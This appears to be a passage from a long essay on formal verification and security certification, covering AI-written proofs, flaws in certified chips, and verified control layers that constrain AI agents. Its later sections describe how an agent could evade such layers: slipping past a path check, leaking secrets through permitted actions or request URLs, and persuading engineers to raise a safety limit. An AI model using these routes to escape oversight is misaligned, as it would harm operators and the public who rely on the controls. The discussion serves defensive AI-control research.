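In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) argues that verification now saves money. Working alone with consumer AI subscriptions, Hickey directed five agents for five weeks and produced an application, a verified compiler and the design of a RISC-V chip. Hickey read none of the proofs, and argues that one person could not have supervised so much machine-written work without a proof checker. The proofs did not cover everything. In the chip design as first submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from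 machine-checked descriptions, and agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. Hickey also specializes in formal methods, and few companies employ such a specialist.

The sceptics accept that proofs now take much less effort. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the hard parts are now the specification, the model of the system and the choice of assumptions. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports the same experience. Claude's proofs needed little human involvement and exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics, but the definitions behind the theorems were harder to write than the proofs.

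Keles adds that when a proof took a team years, other researchers could assume the theorem was worth proving, because the team's reputation depended on it. Experts then reviewed the proof and built on it, and some of the verified systems still turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those experts can review.

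All these companies sell AI models or verification services, so none is a neutral judge. The experiments support each side on a different kind of property. "Does not crash" means the same for every program, so Anthropic and Theorem could define it once and apply it to 123 libraries without considering what each was for. Nothing in the method seems to limit it to 123 libraries, so verifying large systems is feasible for properties of this kind.

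People have to work out what "does what it should" means for each program. A product with a thousand features needs a thousand descriptions of what it should do, and the model that Ma and colleagues tested got little more than half of its descriptions right. That model is older than Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote most of Philipp's checkers, so the rate may already be higher. But even a better model has to learn from someone what the product is for. This is less of a problem for the pumping-station gateway, because an engineer at the water company can read its entire specification in a few minutes.

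### How much people still have to read

| Work | Written by AI | Left for people to read or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | About 180 million lines of proof | The no-crash property, the 239 test programs, the models of RISC-V and Linux |
| Kohli and Chaudhuri | About 6.5 million lines of proof | About 1% of the code base |
| Philipp, security software | Most of 78,000 lines of code, with 49,280 proof obligations | Every specification, compared with its published standard; the excluded code; the compiler |
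| Philipp, solver checkers | About 132,000 lines of code and proof | The specifications, the programs that read input files, part of Verus |
| Hickey | About 20,000 lines of code and proof in Lean, plus about 23,000 lines of chip design | About 1,900 lines that restate the theorems more simply; the parts of the chip design that do not come from machine-checked descriptions |

The line count for Signal's proof comes from EconoTimes. DeepMind's own summary gives only "over three million" lines. If people had to review 1% of the larger count, they had about 65,000 lines to read. At 200 lines an hour, which is optimistic for formal mathematics, one reader would need 325 hours, or about eight working weeks, compared with the four weeks the agents took to write the whole proof.

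Hickey reduces the amount people have to read by having the agents restate each theorem in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the restatement. A reader who checks only the restatement may underestimate what the agents proved but can't overestimate it. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of work for the company's own cryptographic library. Agents write the proofs, and people review the translation of published standards into formal language, where the SSH mistake would have been visible.

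### What a certification body would need

A laboratory that received millions of lines of proof would have to run the proof checker itself, on its own computer and from a clean copy, because an agent's report of success is not evidence. It would not have to read the proofs. Running the checker takes little computing time. Rechecking the answers to all 3,726 questions took about 22 minutes on Philipp's laptop, and a full run of GNATprove on the security software takes hours. A second checker written by different programmers would guard against a bug in the first.

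The laboratory would also need a complete list of what the proof assumes without proving, including any code it excludes. Philipp required his agents to supply such a list, called a trust manifest, and a program compared it with the code. The manifests are not yet signed by an outsider or tied to a particular binary. A certification body would have to require both because its certificate covers one exact version. Proofs about binaries have an advantage here because the theorem is about the file the customer installs.

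Evaluators should spend most of their time on the specification. Someone other than the agents should write the requirements before the work starts. Otherwise the agents may derive the specification from the code, as the mathematicians on Autodin II ended up doing. An evaluator then has to compare the formal specification with the requirements and with any published standard. This evaluator must be able to read Lean or Rocq and also understand the software's application, such as pumps or encryption.

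Reading alone will miss errors, so the laboratory should also introduce faults into the product and confirm that the proof fails. For the gateway, it could restore the one-byte overflow, change the limit from 8 to 80, and let the agent write to the stored limit. If the proof still succeeds after any of these changes, that points to a gap in the specification. Ma and colleagues applied this test by requiring each of their 500 specifications to reject the original faulty code.

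Ordinary tests would still have to cover whatever lies outside the theorem. The laboratory would connect the product to equipment from other makers, run the official test values, measure timing, and compare the model of the processor with the real processor. The SSH and FrodoKEM mistakes show that the laboratory needs these tests even when every obligation has been proved.

In return, certification bodies could handle patches much faster. If an agent can redo the proof within days of a repair, evaluators need to examine only changes to the specification, the machine model and the list of assumptions. When none of these has changed and the new proof passes, a certification body would have good grounds to treat the patch as a minor change, and the water company could repair its gateway and keep it certified.

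## Vulnerabilities found in certified and verified products

Public records give some idea of how often products need repairs after certification. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists known flaws in software and hardware, and the Common Criteria Portal lists certificates, but neither refers to the other. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University connected them in *sec-certs* (2023), and the sec-certs database grew out of that study.

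### Matching certificates to known flaws

The team collected 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were still active. Each entry in the vulnerability database lists the affected products, with separate fields for the maker, product and version. A program compared these fields with the title of each certificate. It accepted a match only if the maker was identical, the first two parts of the version number agreed, and the names were similar enough. A certified product with version 5.1.2 could therefore match an entry for version 5.1.

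Two of the researchers checked the program's matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct. The program linked 684 certificates (13%) to a product in the database, and 362 (7%) to at least one known vulnerability. The 7% is probably too low, because the program could not link most certified products to the database. Just over half of the 684 linked certificates had a known vulnerability. That share is probably too high for certified products in general, because a product often enters the database only when someone reports a flaw in it.

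The 362 products had 3,114 vulnerabilities between them. Excluding smart cards, 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date and 41% before. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk, cites this figure as "6 in 10" in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. The figure is a share of the matched vulnerabilities, not of certified products.

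A flaw that became public after certification was normally already in the certified version when the laboratory examined it. Either the laboratory missed it or the Security Target did not cover the faulty part. The other 41% of flaws were already public when the certificate was issued, which looks worse, but many of them may be false alarms. A maker can patch a flaw without changing the part of the version number that the program compares, and the certification documents don't list which patches the maker has applied.

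Buffer overflows were the most common type of flaw, with 892 cases. Together with other out-of-bounds reads and writes, they make up between 29% and 45% of the total, depending on how many flaws fall under more than one type. Claude's no-crash proofs rule out these errors, so proving that one general property could have prevented a large share of the known flaws in certified products.

### Whether higher levels help

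The team then tested whether products certified to stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. For each product, they counted the vulnerabilities that became public while its certificate was valid and averaged their scores on a standard severity scale. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative value means that vulnerabilities tended to be fewer or less severe when requirements were stricter.

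| Requirement | Correlation with number | Correlation with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Keeping track of versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Systematic repair of flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The assurance level has almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities. It has some correlation with their severity, but Janovsky and colleagues overstate it by calling it strong, because a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. Version tracking has the largest correlation with severity. It is hard to see how tracking versions could make a flaw less severe, so the more likely explanation is that companies that keep good records are also careful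 in other ways.

The correlation in the last row, +0.06, goes in the opposite direction. The researchers reported finding no positive correlations, but their one-sided test looked only for negative ones. In a test for positive correlations, this one would have been found to be significant at the same confidence level. The likely and harmless explanation is that companies with a procedure for handling flaws publish more of them, so the counts partly measure how open a company is.

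Product type also distorts the comparison. Most products at the upper levels are smart cards and chips, but the team had to exclude smart cards from the analysis because the industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. The team found only two distinct smart-card flaws, affecting 23 certificates. These correlations are therefore of little use for judging EAL6 and EAL7, where formal models begin.

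Researchers also look hardest at products that are popular, easy to buy and valuable to break. A well-known operating system gets far more scrutiny than a data diode, and would have more recorded flaws even if the two were equally well made. Similarly, Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a tester finds by fuzzing depends on how many bugs earlier testers have already removed, as well as on the tester's skill.

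Finally, the program could not tell whether a flaw was inside the target of evaluation. For example, according to the report on one certified network camera, attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, but the program would still count a flaw there against the camera.

The study shows that certified products have the same common types of flaw as open-source software. It has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification reduces vulnerabilities.

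It also reviews 25 official updates to certificates of products with known vulnerabilities, which give a glimpse of how flaws are handled after they are found. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. Another only changed the manual so that customers would keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Several dismissed a flaw as outside the evaluated part of the product, with the reasoning in a confidential report. Makers also seem to withdraw few certificates because of flaws. Of 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability.

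### ROCA

The best-documented failures at higher certification levels are in chips that store cryptographic keys. In October 2017, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw in a software library from Infineon, a German chip maker. The library had been in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years.

Infineon's library generated keys for RSA, a method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA key is based on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is part of the public key, but it should be practically impossible to work out the primes from it. The library chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to find. An attacker with only the public key could work out the primes using $20,000 to $40,000 of computing time for a key of the common 2,048-bit length, or $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key. The researchers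 confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys. In a random sample of 130,000 Estonian citizens, 55% had a vulnerable key on their identity card.

Laboratories keep their detailed findings confidential, so outsiders can only infer why the evaluators missed this. The keys would have passed ordinary tests because they all worked, and the random number generator would have passed tests of randomness because it was sound. Nemec and colleagues noticed the structure only by statistically analysing a large number of keys exported from smart cards, without seeing any code.

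A formal proof could easily have missed the flaw in Infineon's library too. If the specification had required only two prime numbers of the right length, the library would have met it, and the proof would have been correct. The specification would also have needed to require that an attacker could not predict the primes, which is much harder to express and to prove.

The flaw spread because makers build certified products from other certified products. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 others that referred to those 16. Even governments had trouble working out what was affected. A June 2017 memo to all EU members named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn until September, shortly before local elections with online voting, that its cards were vulnerable. The cards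 used the same library as the products in the memo, but a different certified chip.

### TPM-Fail

Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) store a computer's cryptographic keys and sign data with them. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed how long several TPMs took to sign data. Each signature uses the secret key and a fresh secret number. Two of the TPMs, one from STMicroelectronics and one from Intel, finished sooner when that number began with several zeros. An attacker could collect thousands of signatures, keep the quickest, and calculate the key from them.

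The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at EAL4+. The attack on it required about 40,000 signatures and 80 minutes, using a program with administrator rights on the same computer. The certificate that the researchers cite for the chip dates from 2018, so the flaw became public within two years of certification. Intel's TPM, which is software running on a small processor inside the chipset, was easier to attack. The researchers recovered a key from it over a network in about five hours.

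The laboratory's failure is harder to excuse than the failure in the ROCA case. The certification was supposed to cover side channels, timing leaks had been well known for many years, and programmers knew how to make the running time independent of the secret. The researchers needed no equipment more specialized than a computer's clock. They want evaluation methods to change continuously as new attacks appear.

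Minerva, a related timing flaw from the same year, probably arose from the way one certified product used another. A certified cryptographic library had a secure set of functions and a fast set, and its Security Target stated that the fast set was not protected against certain side channels. A certified smart card built on this library leaked its key through timing. The researchers who discovered the leak think the card's developer used the fast functions by mistake. The library's certificate was accurate, but the card's evaluators apparently did not notice that the developer had used the fast functions.

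### EUCLEAK

Another flaw in Infineon's chips lasted much longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, estimates that it went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations. The evaluations included the vulnerability analyses required at EAL5 and above. The vulnerable chips include those in YubiKeys, small devices people use to log in to websites.

As in TPM-Fail, the chip needed a new secret number for each signature, and the time taken by one step of the calculation depended on that number. Infineon had tried to hide the secret number by first multiplying it by a random number, but the random number was so small that an attacker could try every possible value. The attacker has to open the device and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes to record its electromagnetic signals. Roche's analysis of the recordings took about a day. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025)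 describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack.

The evaluators had some excuse for missing the vulnerability. The calculation used a standard form of Euclid's algorithm, and Roche knows of no earlier side-channel attack on it. Other researchers had described it as safe, and one widely used library had adopted it as a protection against side channels. Roche's project also took two years, with long breaks, whereas a laboratory works to a deadline.

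But the evaluators could read the source code, while Roche had to reconstruct the calculation from the chip's signals. They also had eighty evaluations in which to find the flaw, though probably far fewer separate chances, because a laboratory can reuse results from an earlier evaluation of the same library. If the first laboratory accepts a calculation as safe, later ones have little reason to look at it again.

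Roche reported the vulnerability to Infineon in April 2024 and published it in September. YubiKey owners cannot update the software on their devices, so older devices remain vulnerable. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German certification body, BSI, later issued new certificates for three TPMs with repaired software and was still examining other products. Roche advises people to keep using a vulnerable YubiKey because it still protects them from fake login pages, which are a much more common danger than an attacker with a probe.

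Much simpler attacks have worked against some certified products. Patel mentions a certified device for entering bank-card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have also found bugs in software with machine-checked proofs, mostly outside the part that the proofs covered. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several computers cooperate over a network: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

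- Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Three were in specifications. One of these was supposed to guarantee that the system carried out each request exactly once, but it did not.
- Two were in the verification tools, which could report success after the prover had failed.

The study found no bugs in the protocols that the teams had proved correct, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems of this kind. The proofs had therefore removed the errors they were meant to remove, but users could still lose data or get wrong answers.

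One of the eleven bugs would be serious in the pumping-station gateway. A client of Verdi could put special characters in a request to make the server read it as more than one command. If the gateway's checker read a message as "raise by 1 bar" but the pump controller read it as "raise by 1 bar" followed by "raise by 20 bar", the pipes would burst even though the proof about the 8-bar rule was correct. The gateway should therefore write a new message to the controller from the numbers it has checked, and never pass on the agent's own text.

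In a more encouraging study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

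They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. According to Donaldson, it consists of 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines that define the meaning of the languages involved, and 32,000 lines of proof. At first, Csmith found errors in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover. It also found that CompCert could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The formal description of the processor had left out that limit, much as the model of the gateway left out the size of a byte. CompCert's developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. Yang and colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code.

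The comparison of CompCert, a verified C compiler, with unverified compilers is some of the best evidence that proofs reduce bugs in practice, because the same tool tested them all. The comparison isn't perfect, since CompCert supports fewer optimisations than its larger rivals and so has fewer places for bugs.

Spectre, the 2018 processor flaw, affected both verified and unverified software. It showed how much an attacker could learn through timing leaks, which seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover. Spectre lets an attacker read data but not change it, so it could expose a PIN stored in the gateway but would not break the 8-bar rule.

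### The attack on a verified helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012, tested verified software on real vehicles, including Boeing's unmanned helicopter Little Bird. Before the programme's engineers changed the helicopter's software, a red team (hackers working for the project) could take control of it. The engineers then divided the software into partitions, ran them on seL4 to keep them separate, and replaced some of the critical programs with verified ones.

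*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) describes the second attack, in which the red team had six weeks and began with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. The team failed to get out of that part or interfere with the flight controls.

This is close to what the gateway needs if an agent takes over its message reader. The test was also tougher than an ordinary penetration test, because the hackers didn't have to find their own way in. But starting an attacker inside a software partition does not test the system against radio jamming, false sensor readings or hardware tampering. The trial also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the engineers redesigned the system at the same time. Strict partitions might have stopped this red team even without a verified kernel. Testing a third helicopter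 with the new design but an ordinary kernel would have helped separate the two effects.

The result also comes from one team with a fixed time to work, and a failed attack proves little by itself, as Anderson's panel warned. The proofs supply some of the missing evidence here, since they cover attacks on the kernel that the red team didn't think of.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

ROCA, TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK were all mistakes in how a manufacturer implemented a sound method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a different kind of problem. While testing unreleased AI models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public,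 and the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, The Record, 2026).

Common Criteria certification doesn't protect against weak cryptographic algorithms, because the Common Criteria leave it to others to assess how strong an algorithm is. Formal verification doesn't protect against them either, because proofs that a protocol keeps messages secret usually assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. If an attacker can solve it, the proof no longer shows that the messages are secret.

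A weak algorithm can also affect far more products than a faulty library, because competing manufacturers all use the same algorithm. Their customers will have to switch to another algorithm and replace any device whose software they cannot update. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own move to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Once someone names the weak algorithms, the sec-certs database should help owners find affected products quickly, because the Masaryk team's software already extracts algorithm and library names from certification documents.

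This discovery poses little risk to the pumping-station gateway, because the gateway accepts a new pressure limit only from the keypad inside its cabinet. If its maker had instead let engineers change the limit remotely with a digital signature, an attacker who could forge that signature could raise the limit from 8 bar to 80. The proof would still hold, because it shows only that the gateway enforces whatever limit it has accepted.

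## Verified control layers around AI models

If the water company asked for a certificate for the AI model itself, the laboratory would have no complete specification to examine it against and no code it could read. Standards for aircraft and medical software rely on reviewing source code and tracing the paths through it. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that this does not work for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Ordinary tests are an unreliable substitute. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to the formatting of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

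### What can be certified about a model

Exact proofs are possible for small neural networks with a narrow task. Researchers have proved safety properties of ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions and uses networks of about 300 neurons. But the general problem is NP-complete, so the time any known method needs can grow exponentially with network size. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far too few for a language model. A proof also requires the network's weights, which companies often keep secret.

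Levy and Perl therefore propose to certify a measured failure rate. A public authority first chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of inputs that the certificate covers, such as camera images with a certain amount of glare. A program called RoMA then randomly varies one input many times within that range and records the model's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. A second program, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact calculation took hours.

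Very small failure rates are difficult to verify with gRoMA because it needs so many test inputs. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the average of *n* independent scores between 0 and 1 falls more than *t* below its expected value with probability at most e^(−2*nt*²). For 99% confidence, *n* must be at least 2.3/*t*². An error margin of half a percentage point requires about 92,000 inputs, which is practical. But Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency brake, for which they adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion. They note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but don't give it. A margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 × 10^18 inputs, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million inputs a second.

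RoMA also measures only random failures, not deliberate attacks. An agent that misreads one random message in a million may misread every message that an attacker has designed to be misread. A certified failure rate could help the water company choose between two models, but the company would still need the 8-bar check.

### A proof that covers every possible request

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the agentic framework but not the model. The framework is the conventional software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. The proof assumes that the model may request anything.

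They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In their program, the AI model is a procedure that returns an action but contains no code. With no code to check, the verifier must allow for every value of the action type, which is called "havoc". If the gateway's action type is raise(*d*), where *d* is any integer, the proof must hold for raise(1), raise(250) and raise(−40).

The theorem is a forward simulation between an abstract design *M* and an implementation *I*. In both, an action *a* takes the system from a state *s* to a new state *s*′ and emits an event *e* at the boundary. For the gateway, the event is either "forward *d*" or "nothing", which stands for a refusal. The safety policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is a statement about one such step. The gateway's policy could be that if *e* is "forward *d*", then *p* + *d* ≤ 8. The engineers choose a relation *R* between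 the states of the two systems and a relation *Q* between their events, and then prove four things:

- Safe design: Π_M holds at every step of the design, for every possible sequence of actions.
- Matching start: the two starting states are related by *R*.
- Matching steps: whenever the implementation takes a step on action *a* from a state related to a design state, the design can take a step on the same *a*, with an event related by *Q* and a new state related by *R*.
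- Transfer of the policy: for every such pair of steps, if the design's step satisfies Π_M, the implementation's step satisfies Π_I.

As in any forward simulation, each run of the implementation therefore has a matching run of the design, here with the same actions. The design is safe for all sequences, so every step of its run satisfies Π_M, and hence every step of the implementation's run satisfies Π_I, whatever the model requests.

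The gateway with the one-byte overflow fails the matching condition, as it did in the earlier simulation proof. The policy is about events, so it also covers each message the gateway sends. A program therefore could not send the pump to 26 bar and back while handling one command.

Havoc makes the proof cover every request, but the proof checks only the stated policy. At a setting of 6, raise(−40) gives −34. This command is absurd, but it doesn't make the proof fail because −34 is below 8. If the maker adds a minimum of 2 bar to the policy, the proof fails until a programmer adds the missing check.

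The theorem is about events in a mathematical model. It applies to the pump only if every effect that the agent can have on the outside world passes through the layer and appears in the model as an event, an assumption that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. This is easier to justify for the gateway, because it is a separate box and its Security Target already assumes that no other cable leads to the pump controller. It is much harder to justify for a framework that runs on an ordinary computer, where the agent may find another route to the disk or the network.

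### The PocketFlow proof and its gaps

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. Their version offers the model four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, and Dafny checked each proof in 2.5 seconds or less.

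An AI that can see the code may write a specification that merely describes the code, as the mathematicians on Autodin II ended up doing. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the AI while it wrote the safety property, then repeated the runs with the code visible.

One of the example agents retrieves documents, and its important action is adding a document to its list of documents read. The template for safety properties had entries for files and tools but none for documents. With the code hidden, the AI used the tool list to represent the document list, and the proof restricted which documents the agent could read. With the code visible, the AI left the tool list empty because the agent called no tools. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and the proof placed no restriction on documents. This specification passed all three automatic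 quality checks, including one for empty specifications. Moon and Varshney want a further check that each safety claim has something to apply to.

The printed theorem may have another gap. It requires the name of each file the agent reads to start with the name of the permitted folder. The name "/work/../payroll" starts with "/work", but on most computers the two dots mean "go up one level", so the name leads outside the folder. Unless other code simplifies the name before the check, an agent could read the payroll without breaking the rule that Dafny verified.

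Anyone who relies on this proof has to trust:

- the policy, and the relations *R* and *Q*;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the model's raw text into one of the four actions;
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler.

The guarantee doesn't require trust in the model, its training or its instructions, but the proof covers only a mathematical description of the program. Dafny's compiler produces the Python code that runs, and Moon and Varshney checked that code only with tests. The guarantee also excludes Python itself, the operating system and the hardware.

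Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. That holds for the theorem, but its assumptions become less reliable because a more capable model is better at finding a way around the layer. They mention one such way, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for almost a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", it can do almost anything, and the policy can do little to constrain it. PocketFlow has four kinds of action and the gateway has one or two. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried the method on a large commercial framework with dozens of kinds of action.

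### Governable AI

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed a box much like the gateway, for use against an AI they assume is infinitely intelligent and determined to cause a catastrophe. The AI runs on one device. Only a second device is connected to the brakes, motors or pumps, and a rule module on it checks every command.

The rules are separate from the program. Officials write them in something close to ordinary language and sign them digitally on a computer that stays offline, and the module rejects rules without a valid signature. A water company could change the pressure limit for a new district without modifying the verified code, and it could require three of its five managers to sign.

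The module may also replace a forbidden command with a permitted one, for example by reducing a steering angle to the maximum allowed. This makes sense for a car, which always needs a steering command, but less sense for the pump. If an agent mistakenly requests 26 bar when the setting is 6, dropping the command leaves the setting at 6, while reducing the request to the maximum allowed raises the setting to 8.

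Wang and colleagues give a nine-step proof that every command that reaches the machine is acceptable, provided that the rules are adequate and the module's code is correct. The signatures ensure that the device runs the genuine module with the genuine rules, so the AI cannot replace the rules, and the module corrects every command according to them. The proof assumes that some set of rules *r* is good enough, meaning that rectify(*c*, *r*, *s*) is an acceptable command for every command *c* and state *s*. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave the quality of the rules to legislators and specialists. They do not prove that the code is correct, but they argue that engineers could verify so simple a program.

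They are too confident about cryptography when they write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try every key. The security of digital signatures rests on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so an AI might find a much faster way to forge them.

The experiments are small. GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, planned routes on grid maps. Without the module, it succeeded on 90% of the 3×3 maps and 10% of the 7×7 maps. With the module, which rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, it succeeded every time. This shows that a checker can help a model that plans badly, but it is weak evidence that the checker would stop an attacker. In separate tests, a Linux prototype refused to load altered rules and stopped another program from opening the connection to the motors.

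### Proofs about agent skills

Even approved tools can be dangerous. Agents increasingly load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts written by other people, and a script may do much more than its name suggests. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) proposes that each skill come with a list of the capabilities it needs and a proof that it uses no others.

The proposal combines three methods. The first examines the skill's scripts without running them and works out the largest set of effects they could have. If a script builds and runs new code, the analysis counts every effect as possible. The second is a dispatcher that blocks every tool call outside *D*, much like Moon and Varshney's layer. The third searches all sequences of calls up to a certain length for one that changes something without a matching log entry. In Metere's example, a skill's declaration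 lists only fetching web pages and reading saved copies, but the analysis shows that it also writes files.

Metere's published software is much weaker than the theory. It looks for dangerous operations by matching patterns in a script's text, so it may miss an operation whose name the script assembles from two halves. It also replaces the proposed logical solver with a search that tries every sequence of calls. With |*D*| capabilities and *K* calls, there are (|*D*| + 1)^*K* sequences. A computer can search the about 214 million sequences for ten capabilities and eight calls, but no computer can search the about 10^60 in Metere's example, which has three capabilities and 100 calls.

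The theory has problems too. Metere's definition of containment counts every capability the model requests, even those the dispatcher refuses. A model can request anything, so a single refused request would break the property the main theorem is supposed to establish. If the methods are sound, the argument does support the more useful claim that no undeclared capability takes effect.

Metere also calculates that a hijacked model can leak at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits of information per call, where |*D*| is the number of capabilities, or about 3.5 bits with ten capabilities. This bound counts only which capability the model uses and ignores the data it sends, such as an entire password file, which can fit in the URL of one request to a permitted website.

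| Design | What the mathematics covers | What exists | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every sequence of actions through a narrow interface | A small verified framework, translated into Python | That no effect bypasses the layer, and that the policy is complete |
| Wang and colleagues | Only genuine rules and a genuine module can run | A Linux prototype | That the rules are adequate and the module's code is correct |
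| Metere | A skill uses only the capabilities it declares | Pattern matching and a limited search | That the patterns find every effect, and that the software running the skill is correct |

Moon and Varshney's work is the closest to what a certification laboratory could use, because it includes a machine-checked proof about a defined program. Their abstract design and policy resemble the formal policy model that the Common Criteria require from level EAL6 upward. The gateway's maker could combine their work with Wang and colleagues' signed rules. It could also use Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Metere notes that Cedar's developers have formally verified the program that applies the rules.

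### What a boundary can enforce

Moon and Varshney call a property "boundary-enforceable" if a program can decide whether it holds from the requested action, the resulting event and the state that the control layer keeps. Many of the harms people fear from agents involve an action that the layer can check this way and restrict.

| Aim | A rule that the layer can check | Harm that the rule still allows |
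|---|---|---|
| Limit network access | Connect only to listed addresses | Sending secrets to a listed address |
| Limit spending | Keep the month's total below £1,000 | Wasting £999 |
| Protect files | Delete only in the temporary folder | Overwriting other files with nonsense |
| Protect the pipes | Keep the setting at 8 bar or less | Changing the pressure so often that the pipes wear out |

An engineer can deal with most of the right-hand column by adding rules. The layer can restrict overwriting as well as deletion, and with a clock it can limit how often the pressure changes. Leaks are harder to stop because noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, while the policy Π checks only one step of one run. An agent that knows a secret can therefore hide it in its choice of permitted actions.

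The layer usually cannot check whether the agent's statements are true. Suppose the agent sends the engineers a daily report. The layer can check the report's length and recipient, and if the report gives the current pressure setting, the layer can compare that number with its own record. But it cannot check the claim that "pump 3 is in good condition" because it has no information about pump 3.

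Persuasion is more dangerous, because it can defeat the rules that the layer does enforce. The agent could tell an engineer that the new pipes tolerate 80 bar and that the limit is out of date. If the engineer believed this, opened the cabinet and typed in 80, the layer would have permitted every message and every theorem would still hold. The company could restrict the agent to a fixed list of messages, such as "please inspect pump 3". The layer could then handle part of the problem, but the agent could no longer explain an unusual fault.

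A control layer can do even less about harmful advice. When a chatbot's only action is to show text to the person who asked for it, the harm comes later, when that person acts on it. For properties such as the harmlessness of advice, Moon and Varshney recommend statistical methods that examine the model's output. They mention BEAVER, which calculates bounds on how often a model's output meets a condition such as containing no personal data, and C³LLM, which estimates the risk of harmful answers over a whole conversation.

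A series of permitted actions can also add up to harm. If the danger lies in a total or a rate, the layer can track it and, for example, enforce a monthly cap on payments that a hundred payments of £99 would break, even if each one is below the limit for single payments. Whether other combinations are harmful depends on facts outside the layer. An agent might lower the water pressure to the permitted minimum of 2 bar while firefighters are using the hydrants. The company could connect the fire service's alarm to the gateway and raise the minimum during a fire. But every such addition requires someone to anticipate the danger, makes the specification longer, and gives the company another input to trust.

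### Guaranteed safe AI

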